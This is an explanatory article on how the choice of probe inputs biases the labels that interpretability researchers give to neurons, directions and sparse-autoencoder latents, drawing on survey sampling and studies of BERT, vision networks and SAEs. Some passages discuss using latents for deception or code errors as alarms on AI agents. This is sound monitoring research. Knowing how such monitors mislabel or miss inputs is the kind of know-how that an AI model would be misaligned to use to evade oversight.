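# How the choice of probe inputs biases what we conclude a unit computes

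## Units, activations and probe sets

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by computing many intermediate numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers track. They usually start by picking one number, running a collection of inputs called the probe set through the network, and seeing which inputs make the number large. If it is large on song titles and near zero on the rest of the set, a researcher labels it "song titles" without testing it further.

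Every probe set contains some kinds of input and lacks others, in proportions that somebody chose or, more often, inherited from a convenient dataset. A different probe set can lead to a different label for the same unit, with evidence that looks just as good. Opinion pollsters faced a version of this problem in the 1930s, and survey sampling theory has precise terms for it.

### What counts as a unit

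A unit is any part of a network that gives one number per input, called its activation. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses nearly this definition, which is broad enough to cover most of what researchers study. The simplest unit is a single neuron. For each input, the activations of a layer's neurons define a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Any direction in that space is also a unit, because the point's position along it is one number per input.

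Many recent papers study a third kind of unit, which comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small extra network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned directions. Given the list of activations *a*, the SAE first computes a much longer list *z*, and then rebuilds *a* from it:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat a = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

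The function σ sets weak entries to zero. Training pulls the rebuilt â towards *a* and penalises nonzero entries in *z*, so that few are nonzero on any one input. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with about 34 million entries in *z* on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 entries were nonzero at any given token (a word or piece of a word). Each entry of *z* is called a latent. Many papers write "feature" instead, but McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a technical paper on Google's open collection of SAEs, prefer "latent" because it distinguishes what the autoencoder learned from the concepts the language model may or may not use.

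The word "probe" has a second meaning in this field. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) uses it for a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations, to test whether some piece of information is present there. When the classifier is linear, the literature often calls it a linear probe. "Linear classifier" is the safer name: it is a trained object, and a probe set is a pile of inputs. (A linear classifier does define a direction, so it is also a unit, and one can ask which inputs make it fire.)

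### How a unit gets its description

A description is a readable account of what a unit responds to. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) lists a random sample of descriptions from an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 model, including "references to salt in various contexts" and "terms related to removal and purification processes in scientific contexts". Language models wrote these descriptions because an SAE has far too many latents for people to label by hand.

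In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a large text corpus, through the network in chunks of 256 tokens and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent they took 40 active snippets of 32 tokens, marked the tokens on which it fired, and prompted the language model Llama 3.1 70B to describe what the snippets had in common. One latent fired in phrases such as "will return to", "quickly circle back" and "forced to retreat", and Llama described it as prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often with a sense of return. A scoring model then tried to use the description to tell active snippets from inactive ones. At their prices, describing a million latents would cost about $200.

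The number of examples used to label a latent varies between papers. In *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), GPT-5 labels each latent from the 15 responses that activate it most. In *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the labelling model works from about ten sentences and may answer "Unlabelable" if they share no pattern.

The corpus also varies, and convenience seems to have a large influence on the choice. The snippets in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) come from the first 10,000 sequences of The Pile, a widely used text collection. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) uses only mathematical text to name the latents of GPT-OSS-20B, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. It names 99% of the 131,072 latents, each from the five tokens that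 activated it most strongly in a corpus of about 83.5 million. Presumably some of these latents respond far more strongly to recipes or court filings than to algebra, and their names only reflect the mathematical tokens that activated them most. This does little harm when the names are applied to mathematical text, but they could be quite misleading if someone used them for other kinds of text.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, treats a unit's description as a hypothesis. It grades the evidence for a label as weak if it consists only of selected activating examples, and as moderate if the label predicts activation on unseen examples, both positive and negative. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) also treats its own labels cautiously, as brief anchors for the reader. Prediction on unseen examples is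 a real test, but those examples can come from the same corpus as the original ones, so a label can pass and still miss much of what the unit does.

### One function, two corpora

A unit's activation on input x is f(x), where f is a fixed function once training has ended. The probe set is a sample x₁, …, xₙ from a distribution Q, which depends on the corpus and the rule for picking inputs from it. Researchers usually want to make a claim about a broader target population, which consists of all the inputs the claim should cover. The distribution P describes how often each kind of input occurs in that population.

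In this invented example, a unit fires only on quoted speech and on statements that conceal something, and equally strongly on both. One team records its activations on 10,000 passages of news. Another team uses 10,000 passages from the transcripts of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer and report on their work. No passage contains both quoted speech and a concealing statement, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

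| Corpus | Passages with quotation | Passages with concealment | Active passages | Share with quotation | Share with concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 2,000 | 20 | 2,020 | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| Agent transcripts | 30 | 500 | 530 | 5.7% | 94.3% |

The news team labels the unit "quotation". If its members read 20 randomly chosen active passages, they have about an 82% chance of seeing no concealment. New news passages would confirm the label, since every quotation in them activates the unit and quotations account for 99% of its activity. The transcript team labels the unit "concealment" with much the same support, and neither team has misread its own data.

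Nor did the unit change between the two readings. A given quoted sentence gets the same activation in either corpus. If *q* is the share of inputs with quotation under Q, and *c* the share with concealment, then

$$\Pr_Q(\text{quotation} \mid f(x) > 0) = \frac{q}{q+c}$$

and the right-hand side contains only properties of Q. The network fixes which inputs count as active. How the active inputs divide between quotation and concealment is a fact about the corpus. If the target population were an equal mixture of the two corpora, quotation would account for about 80% of the activity and concealment for 20%, and the only good description would name both. The language model BERT has supplied a real case of one unit that looks different from corpus to corpus.

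The label matters because a safety team looking for an alarm against deceptive agents would pass over a unit labelled "quotation". If the unit had the transcript label instead, the team might install an alarm that goes off at every newspaper interview. Templeton and colleagues reported latents related to deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, and illustrated each latent with examples from the 20 inputs in their dataset that activated it most. They also warned against reading too much into the existence of such latents, because knowing about lies is different from lying.

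Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, formalize the labelling problem in a way that shows where Q enters. They turn a description into a function c(x), the probability that the concept is present in x, and define a similarity between f and c. One such measure is accuracy, the probability that f and c agree once both are reduced to on or off. Since nobody can check every input, researchers compute the average agreement over the probe set and keep the description that scores highest. They prove that, for several common measures, the gap between the score on the probe set and the true similarity shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of probe inputs.

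This guarantee is useful, but it assumes that the inputs are drawn independently from the distribution that defines the true similarity. If they are drawn from Q instead, the score converges to the similarity under Q as n grows, so another million news passages would only make "quotation" look more certain.

The choice of corpus can even determine whether a unit fires at all, and so whether there is anything to describe. Paulo and colleagues studied an SAE for Gemma 2 9B with about 131,000 latents per layer. On their RedPajama sample, 15% of the latents never fired. With chunks of the same length from a version of The Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired. Chunk length also affected the result. When the RedPajama text was in chunks of 1,024 tokens, 5% of the latents never fired.

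### Why one unit may respond to several things

Units commonly respond to apparently unrelated inputs, a property called polysemanticity. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites neuron 1929 of the image classifier ResNet50, which was highly active for both lipstick and wild boars. For text, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats and programming-language tokens.

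The best-known explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features (properties of the input, such as "is in French") than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, with strength *t*, then reading along the three directions gives *t*, −*t*/2 and −*t*/2. Setting the negative values to zero recovers the first feature exactly. Three features can therefore fit into two dimensions, provided they rarely occur together. If all three are present at equal strength, they cancel, and the result is the same as when none is present.

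Suppose the three directions point at 30, 150 and 270 degrees, and a neuron's activation is the vertical coordinate. The activation is *t*/2 for both the first and second features, so it can't distinguish them. If the probe set contained many examples of the first feature and few of the second, we would name the neuron after the first.

A neuron can respond to several features even without crowding. If two features lie at right angles in a plane and are rotated by 45 degrees relative to the two neurons, both neurons respond to both features. Shi and colleagues also describe models in which random initialization happens to place several features on one neuron although spare neurons exist. Nobody has measured how much crowding, rotation and initialization each contribute in a trained network.

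Some neurons that seem polysemantic may be responding to a single word rather than to several concepts. A neuron that fires for both a lender and a riverside, for example, may be responding to the word "bank". In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) tested this with 407 ambiguous words in nine models. Sentences that used the same word in different senses activated more of the same neurons than sentences that used different words for the same meaning.

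SAEs, built partly to undo such mixing, have the same problem. Between 18% and 36% of the latents active on these words did not separate their senses. One GPT-2 latent is publicly labeled "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", yet it fired for 232 different ambiguous words and on 47.5% of all inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that it encodes word form. But firing on nearly half of all inputs seems odd for a word-form detector too, so it is safer to conclude only that the label is wrong.

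A "bank" unit of this kind responds to only one thing, but a corpus of business news would still lead us to label it "finance". Oikarinen and colleagues give a toy example of a neuron that fires on pets. Their probe set has pictures of two dogs and a cat, which activate the neuron, and of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, which don't. Without the last three pictures, "animal" would fit as well as "pet", and with only the dogs, "dog" would fit equally well too. Polysemanticity makes the choice of inputs riskier, but a unit with a single clear meaning can also be mislabeled this way.

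### The vocabulary of survey sampling

*Survey Research Foundations* recounts how the American magazine *Literary Digest* mailed ballots in 1936 to names from telephone directories, car registrations and magazine subscription lists, and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt in the presidential election. Roosevelt won. The forecast was wrong despite about two million replies to some ten million ballots, because during the Depression those lists held too many wealthy households.

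The voters were the target population. The lists were the frame, the collection from which the magazine drew its names, and the people who replied were the sample. Coverage error is error caused by the frame omitting part of the target population, and a larger mailing from the same lists would have repeated it.

Survey statisticians can correct wrong proportions in a sample with weights. Suppose an electorate has 4 million voters with a telephone and 6 million without, and a pollster interviews 100 from each group, or stratum. Each interviewed voter with a telephone then represents 40,000 voters, and each one without represents 60,000. Weighting their answers by these numbers restores the true proportions. If the pollster had interviewed nobody without a telephone, weighting could not correct the sample, because there would be no answers from that stratum to weight.

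| Term | In the 1936 poll | In the study of a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | the voters | all inputs that the claim should cover, as often as they occur (P) |
| Frame | directories, registrations, subscription lists | the corpus that supplies the inputs |
| Sample | the people who replied | the probe set |
| Stratum | voters with a telephone, for instance | a kind of text, such as chat, code or fiction |
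| Weight | voters for whom one reply stands | target inputs for which one probe input stands |

In its *Sampling and Weighting Technical Report, Census of Population, 2016*, Statistics Canada prefers probability sampling for drawing conclusions about a whole population, because it lets statisticians calculate each member's chance of selection and estimate the sampling error. The first 10,000 sequences of a text collection are a probability sample only if someone shuffled the collection beforehand. Even then, they are a random sample of the collection, which may not represent the target population well.

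The polling analogy has two limits. The first helps the interpretability researcher, because a network returns an activation for every input, whereas people can throw a ballot away, and voluntary response made the *Digest*'s skew worse. The second is that the target population is harder to define for a language model. Statistics Canada's *Sampling* defines a target population by the kind of unit, the place, the period and other identifying characteristics. Most of this is settled before polling starts in an election, but there is no electoral roll for a language model's inputs. Anyone who claims that a unit detects concealment has to decide whether the claim covers news, agent transcripts, novels or all of them, and in what proportions.

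## The same unit read with different inputs

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, 2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through BERT, Google's 2018 language model, without changing the model between corpora. For each sentence, they recorded the activations of the final layer's 768 neurons at the marker token that BERT puts at the start of every input. They then picked neurons at random and read the ten sentences in a corpus that activated each neuron most.

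### Three readings of one BERT neuron

Among 164,246 questions from Quora, those that activate neuron 221 most strongly ask about the meaning of songs such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". Among 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, the top ones open with a date and report an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. Among 198,085 sentences from online novels, the top ones describe somebody pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who looked only at the Quora questions would have labeled the neuron "song titles".

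To find out how common this was, the team prepared sets of ten sentences from these three corpora and a fourth, a random subset of Wikipedia. Each set held the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction (an arbitrary blend of all 768 neurons), or ten sentences picked at random. Two people read each set and looked for a shared property. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-activating or random.

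| Ten sentences | Sets | Both readers found a pattern | Readers disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Picked at random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Shi and colleagues point out that the paper reports no confidence intervals. The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 61% to 91% for the neurons and 6% to 31% for the random sentences, so the small samples can't explain the gap between them. However, the top sentences for random directions showed patterns as often as those for neurons. A random direction is an arbitrary blend of neurons, which nobody expects to stand for "song titles", so a pattern in ten top sentences is very weak evidence that a neuron stands for anything.

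Across the four corpora, readers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. This figure is less reliable than the others because only five to eight of the 25 neuron sets come from each corpus. If the published table counts every set, at most five neurons can have a reading from all four corpora.

### Where the patterns come from

One of the three causes Bolukbasi and colleagues give is that the corpora occupy different parts of BERT's activation space. A linear classifier could classify sentences by corpus with high accuracy, so the Quora questions furthest along a direction are in a different part of the space from the novel sentences furthest along it.

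Another cause is that neighbouring sentences in this space tend to be about similar things, so ten sentences from the same far corner will share a topic whether or not the direction tracks that topic. Similarly, people in Italy's northernmost villages mostly speak German, and many in Finland's speak Sámi, even though latitude does not measure language.

To test whether closeness explains the patterns, the team measured how similar the top ten sentences were to one another, and how similar each was to its ten nearest neighbours in the corpus. If the top ten are simply a cluster of near neighbours, the two distributions should overlap. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.026 where readers had found a pattern and 0.010 where they hadn't (p = 0.0004). The difference is in the predicted direction, but both overlaps are tiny, and in two of the four corpora the difference is not significant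 at the 5% level. Closeness probably contributes, but these results don't really establish the paper's conclusion that it is the main source of the patterns.

A few odd sentences are also top sentences for many neurons. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric is a top sentence for 56 neurons, and the 1% of Quora questions furthest from the rest fill 48% of all top-ten places. The illusion persisted after removing this 1%, and also after removing the furthest 10%.

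The last cause is the readers themselves. One found 40 patterns in 25 directions and another found 23 in 40.

BERT's directions may still be meaningful, and the team distinguishes three ways the model could represent a concept. A global concept becomes more common along a direction, from any starting point. A dataset-level concept does so only within one corpus. A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences, with no direction along which it steadily becomes more common. "Song titles" could be a dataset-level or a local concept for neuron 221, and the Quora questions would look the same in either case.

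The team used tokens as a stand-in for concepts to see how many directions are global. For each neuron, they sorted a corpus by activation, split it into five equal groups and counted a token in each group. A neuron-token pair was monotonic if the count rose at every step or fell at every step. They tested 915 tokens that were common in all four corpora, about 700,000 pairs in total.

| Corpora in which the pair is monotonic | Share of pairs |
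|---|---|
| One given corpus | 22.7% to 29.6% |
| Two given corpora | 7.4% to 10.9% |
| Three given corpora | 3.0% to 4.2% |
| All four | 1.9% |

Five counts in random order rise or fall throughout with probability 2/5! = 1/60, or 1.7%. That is the chance level for a single corpus. For four independent corpora it would be (1/60)⁴, about one in 13 million. The 1.9% in the last row is far above that, so BERT does have global directions that survive a change of corpus.

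But only about one in fourteen of the pairs that are monotonic in a given corpus is monotonic in all four corpora. The tokens that change steadily along the most neurons are mostly punctuation and grammatical words, such as the quotation mark, "can" and "is", and few of them would make an interesting label.

### One image neuron, two labels

Vision researchers have a more mechanical way to label neurons, which removes the overeager reader. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) describes it. The method relies on Broden, a collection that merges several image datasets and has labels for 1,197 concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For a neuron *k*, one first finds the threshold that its activation exceeds on only 0.5% of the total area of the probe images. Let M_k(x) be the region of image *x* where the neuron is above its threshold, and L_c(x) the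 region that shows concept *c*. The score for the pair, as Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, write it, is the overlap of the two regions divided by their union:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(k,c) = \frac{\sum_{x} |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_{x} |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The neuron gets the label of the concept with the highest score, and researchers usually ignore scores below 0.04. The probe set affects the result because it fixes the activation threshold, supplies the images in both sums, and limits which concepts can be labels.

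*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022, revised 2023) applied the method twice to the same ResNet18, a network that classifies photographs by type of scene. One run used the 19,733 images of ADE20k and the other used the 10,103 images of Pascal, both of which are parts of Broden. In total, 123 neurons scored high enough for a label in both runs. The two runs gave very different labels to 60 of these neurons according to the main text, or 69 according to the appendix.

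| Neuron | Label from ADE20k (score) | Label from Pascal (score) |
|---|---|---|
| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) |
| 318 | computer (0.079) | TV (0.251) |
| 9 | plant (0.082) | potted plant (0.194) |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |
| 446 | pool table (0.193) | TV (0.086) |

Ramaswamy and colleagues rejected polysemanticity as a general explanation for the changed labels, because only 7 of the 69 relabelled neurons scored above 0.04 for both of their concepts. A neuron labelled "horse" using Pascal usually scored low for horses in ADE20k. Neuron 239 may still be polysemantic and respond to both pool tables and horses.

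This test is weaker than it looks, because a low score can mean that the concept is rare. The neuron is above its threshold on 0.5% of the area by construction. If a concept covers a share *b* of the area, its score cannot exceed

$$\frac{\min(b,\ 0.005)}{\max(b,\ 0.005)}$$

however well the neuron detects it. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Suppose a dog fills 3% of a picture on average. Dogs then cover 0.36% of Pascal's area and 0.015% of ADE20k's, so the highest possible score for "dog" is 0.72 in Pascal and 0.03 in ADE20k. A perfect dog detector would fail the 0.04 test in ADE20k.

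So polysemanticity may account for many more than seven of these neurons, but their labels would still be incomplete. If neuron 239 does respond to both pool tables and horses, each label names only one of them, and the choice of photographs determined which.

When Srivastava and colleagues added faint random noise to the probe photographs (a standard deviation of 0.02, where pixel values run from 0 to 1), up to 28% of the neurons in the deeper layers of a scene classifier received different labels.

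These experiments show that labels change, but not which label is right, because hidden neurons have no known correct labels. A classifier's output neurons do, since each stands for a known class. In *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng (2022) used such neurons to test their labelling method on a ResNet-50 classifier trained on the photo collection ImageNet. The method uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, and gives each neuron the concept whose scores best follow its activations. With ImageNet's validation images as the probe set, it named 95.0% of the output neurons correctly from a list of 1,000 classes. It got 70.5% right with Broden and 46.2% with the small pictures of CIFAR-100. The network, method and list of classes stayed the same, so switching the probe images from ImageNet to CIFAR-100 was enough to cut the share of correct labels by about half.

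ImageNet probably did best because its validation images resemble the network's training images. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing a probe set for this resemblance. To measure it, they retrained only the last layer of their scene classifier, using probe images, to reproduce the original network's predictions. Accuracy reached 75.7% on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal, so ADE20k is the better match, though neither is close. The advice is sensible for claims about inputs that resemble the training data, but less helpful when the claim is about unusual inputs, as it often is in safety work.

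### One concept, two directions

Network Dissection starts with a neuron and looks for a concept that matches it. A concept activation vector (CAV) is instead a direction computed for a chosen concept. Researchers collect inputs with and without the concept, train a linear classifier to separate their activations, and use the classifier's weights as the direction. Here the direction is the unit being studied, so changing the probe inputs changes the unit itself.

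Ramaswamy and colleagues trained such vectors for 32 concepts on ADE20k and again on Pascal. The vectors detect their concepts well. Given a random image with the concept and a random image without it, the classifier ranks them correctly 92% of the time on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal, averaged over concepts. Yet the two vectors for the same concept are almost at right angles. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averages 0.078 in the paper's text and 0.087 in its table. Two random directions in the layer's 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, positive or negative. "Ceiling" had a higher similarity than most concepts, at 0.267, and "rock" had a slightly negative one.

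The authors suspect that differences between the two datasets are responsible. The base rate of "dog" differs, and so does the content of the pictures. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

It would be natural to conclude that the network represents a ceiling in one way for ADE20k and in another way for Pascal. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, give a reason not to. A classifier's weights reflect the concept, but they also reflect everything else that varies in the probe set, because the classifier can separate the two groups better by cancelling unrelated variation. For the textbook case of two groups with the same spread, the best weights are

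$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{+} - \mu_{-})$$

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations with and without the concept, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how activations vary within each group.

For example, a layer might have two neurons, with the concept always adding 1 to the first and nothing to the second. The unrelated variation in the two neurons has a correlation of 0.9 in probe set A and −0.9 in probe set B. The formula gives weights proportional to (1, −0.9) for A and (1, 0.9) for B. Their cosine similarity is (1 − 0.81)/(1 + 0.81), or about 0.10. This is close to what Ramaswamy and colleagues found, even though the concept has the same effect on the network in both sets.

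Pahde and colleagues propose using the difference of averages, μ₊ − μ₋, as the direction instead. In the example it is (1, 0) for both sets. They tested this on real networks by adding artificial concepts to images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, so they could compute the true direction. The difference of averages was closer to the true direction than the classifier's weights were in every layer they tried, though the weights were better at telling the two groups apart. But if most dogs in a probe set appear with their owners, the difference of averages will include the owners too.

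The low cosines show that a direction from one probe set may be a poor substitute for a direction from another, but not that the network has two representations of "ceiling". Whether it has one or two, it is hard to justify calling any single vector "the ceiling direction".

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested both methods on only one scene classifier, but *CoProNN* (2024) reports the same sensitivity for explanations of ImageNet's animal classes. Broden's examples of "striped" were patches of tiger and fish, whereas its examples of "dotted" and "chequered" were clothes, materials or computer drawings. A direction trained on dotted dresses may do little to explain how a network recognises a leopard.

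### Newer models and broader corpora

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) still lists the BERT illusion among the known weaknesses of top-activating examples. But the BERT experiment used one number per sentence from the final layer, while most current work reads activations token by token, often in middle layers and through an SAE. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked informally at layers 2 and 7 and believed the illusion occurs there too, but they did not do a full analysis. Two studies from 2026 provide better evidence because they test SAE latents in more recent models.

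In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) changed the form of the inputs but kept their meaning, using 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts one into the other, so the two versions differ only in script. Karne ran the sentences through Google's Gemma 3 27B and picked latents that fired on both a sentence's English original and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose public label described a topic. Judging by such a label, the latent should fire on every version of the sentence. In the deepest layer tested, the latents failed to fire on 7.3% of English paraphrases, 15.4% of Russian originals, 25.6% of Serbian sentences in Latin script and 34.6% of the same sentences in Cyrillic. One latent labeled "Olympic athletes" failed to fire on a sentence about a visually impaired skier only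 when it was in Serbian Cyrillic.

The selection rule favored English and Russian, so the gap between them and Serbian is an upper bound. It favored neither Serbian script, yet the Cyrillic version had 1.35 times as many misses as the Latin one. This confirms the older finding that a label can fail on inputs unlike those it was based on, and that a reader can't tell this from the label. But the failure here is much milder than that of a neuron whose apparent meaning changes from song titles to dated historical events. Even in the worst case, these latents fired about two times out of three, and versions of a sentence in different languages shared many more active latents than unrelated sentences did.

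van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, changed the corpus. They took about 250 latents per experiment from SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. As Paulo and colleagues did, they had language models describe each latent and score the description, and they repeated this with The Pile (which matches the SAEs' training data), the web corpus C4, Wikipedia and code from GitHub. Average scores hardly moved on some measures. On Pythia-160M, for example, the score for telling active text from inactive text stayed between 0.655 and 0.688, where 0.5 is chance. The scores of individual latents moved a lot. The ten best latents on The Pile and the ten best on C4 overlapped only 0.68 times as much as two random lists would, even though both corpora consist of general text.

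Corpus choice is probably not the only cause of the disagreement between The Pile and C4. When the researchers redrew the examples from the same corpus, the top-ten lists were about as unstable on three of the four measures, so much of the disagreement may be noise from small samples. Labels of SAE latents may also change less across corpora than those of BERT neurons, since automatic measures of text similarity found that a latent's descriptions stayed similar in wording. But these measures stayed high even when scores varied widely, so they may be too coarse to detect a wrong label.

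A broad corpus might avoid the problem altogether. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) make this argument for their study of GPT-2 and Pythia models, *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*. They chose "next-token neurons", whose output weights line up with one particular token, so that strong activation pushes the model towards predicting that token. They argue that such a neuron should do the same job in any text. They also took their prompts from The Pile, which combines code, books, academic writing and other sources. For the 50 cases they tabulate, the top prompts came from between two and nine of these sources, most often four.

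The argument about next-token neurons is plausible, but it covers only neurons chosen for this property, and its evidence comes from weights rather than probe inputs. The argument about breadth is less convincing because, as Neo and colleagues concede, the illusion could return if a neuron reaches its maximum only in one kind of text. The top prompts would then all be of that kind.

This seems to happen often in BERT. For every neuron and every pair of corpora, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the activation ranges of the top ten sentences from each corpus. The ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten top sentences from one corpus activated the neuron more strongly than any sentence from the other. If a researcher merged two such corpora, the new top ten would all come from one of them. For a neuron of this kind, merging the Quora questions with the novels would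 hide one of the two readings.

It is safer to keep the corpora apart and label the unit once for each. Yan and colleagues make consistency across probe sets one of their two central requirements for labelling neurons. Bootstrap tests, which resample a single probe set, can estimate how much of the variation comes from sampling alone. If the labels agree across corpora, the claim has passed a test that the label "song titles" would have failed. Any differences between the labels can help the researcher choose which kinds of text to examine next.

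## Stating the claim and the inputs it covers

A label such as "deception" is too vague to test. One researcher may use it to mean that the unit fires on all deceptive texts, and another that it fires only on deceptive texts. Either claim can be true while the other is false, and a probe set that tests one may be useless for the other. A researcher therefore has to write out the claim and say which inputs it covers before choosing probe inputs.

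### Four claims behind one label

| Claim | Score | What the probe set needs |
|---|---|---|
| The unit fires on most inputs that have the concept | Recall | Inputs with the concept, of every kind found in the target population |
| Most inputs that fire the unit have the concept | Precision | Inputs that fire the unit, in the proportions of the target population |
| The description predicts how strongly the unit fires | Correlation | Inputs from the whole range of activation, including zero, in the same proportions |
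| The claim holds in every domain | Any of these, once per domain | A separate sample from each domain |

The first two claims need a threshold above which the unit counts as firing. All four need a definition of the concept, which can be hard to give. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, point out that even "years between 2000 and 2003" is ambiguous, because English speakers differ on whether "between" includes the endpoints. "Deception" is much more ambiguous, since it could cover a text that mentions a lie, a character who tells one, or a false statement by the model itself.

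Recall is easy to neglect, because researchers usually start from inputs that fire the unit, and these can't reveal what it misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for misses in an SAE with about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They gave a language model 15 snippets that activated a latent, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of these fired the latent. Among 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test, 82 fired on half the new snippets or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poorly matched snippets don't seem to explain the misses. In a blind check, people rated 79% of the snippets that failed to fire as indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, compared with 83% of further real examples.

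This test of recall is lenient because the new snippets imitate inputs that already activated the latent. A "harmful requests" latent could pass it and still fail to activate on any harmful request written in a style absent from the corpus.

A description can also do well on precision and badly on recall. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which scores descriptions in four separate ways, gives the example of a unit that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but has the description "belt". The natural text that activated the unit most strongly fit the description, but sentences a language model wrote about belts often failed to activate it. Selecting descriptions by one score can also make another score worse. When Puri and colleagues kept the 10% of descriptions of Llama 3.1 8B neurons that best predicted activations in a simulation, the group's precision-based score was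 lower than the average for all the descriptions.

The opposite failure, where a latent fires on inputs its label doesn't cover, matters more for an alarm. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, considers shutting down an AI when its "code error" latent fires too much, but rejects the idea because the latent also fires on many things that are not code errors. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but let some real errors through.

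Testing the claim about every domain requires a separate sample from each one, because an average can hide a failure. If recall is 95% on English inputs and 20% on Serbian inputs, a sample that is 95% English and 5% Serbian still has an overall recall of 91%.

Differences in score between domains can also be noise. Van der Ben and colleagues found that redrawing examples from the same corpus could change latents' scores about as much as changing the corpus. If a description scores well on Wikipedia and badly on code, a researcher should therefore draw at least two samples from each before concluding that the unit behaves differently on code.

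### How the base rate changes the scores

For a unit that is either on or off, three numbers determine all the scores in this section: the recall *r*, the false-positive rate *s* (the share of inputs without the concept that fire the unit) and the base rate *b*. Precision is the share of firing inputs that have the concept. Vision researchers apply intersection over union (IoU) to regions of an image, but it can also be applied to whole inputs. It is then the number of inputs that have the concept and fire the unit, divided by the number that have the concept, fire the unit or do both.

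$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + s(1-b)}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{rb}{b + s(1-b)}$$

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random input with the concept activates the unit more than a random input without it, with ties counting as half. For an on/off unit it equals (1 + *r* − *s*)/2. Correlation compares the activation f(x) with the activation c(x) that the description predicts:

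$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(f(x),\,c(x))}{\sigma_f\,\sigma_c}$$

where the σ's are standard deviations. It is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

Suppose a unit fires on 90% of inputs with the concept and on 1% of inputs without it. The table shows its scores at four base rates, where c(x) is 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise.

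| Score | Base rate 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| AUROC | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Precision | 98.9% | 90.9% | 47.6% | 8.3% |
| IoU | 0.891 | 0.826 | 0.452 | 0.082 |
| Correlation | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.650 | 0.271 |
| Agreement rate | 94.5% | 98.1% | 98.9% | 99.0% |

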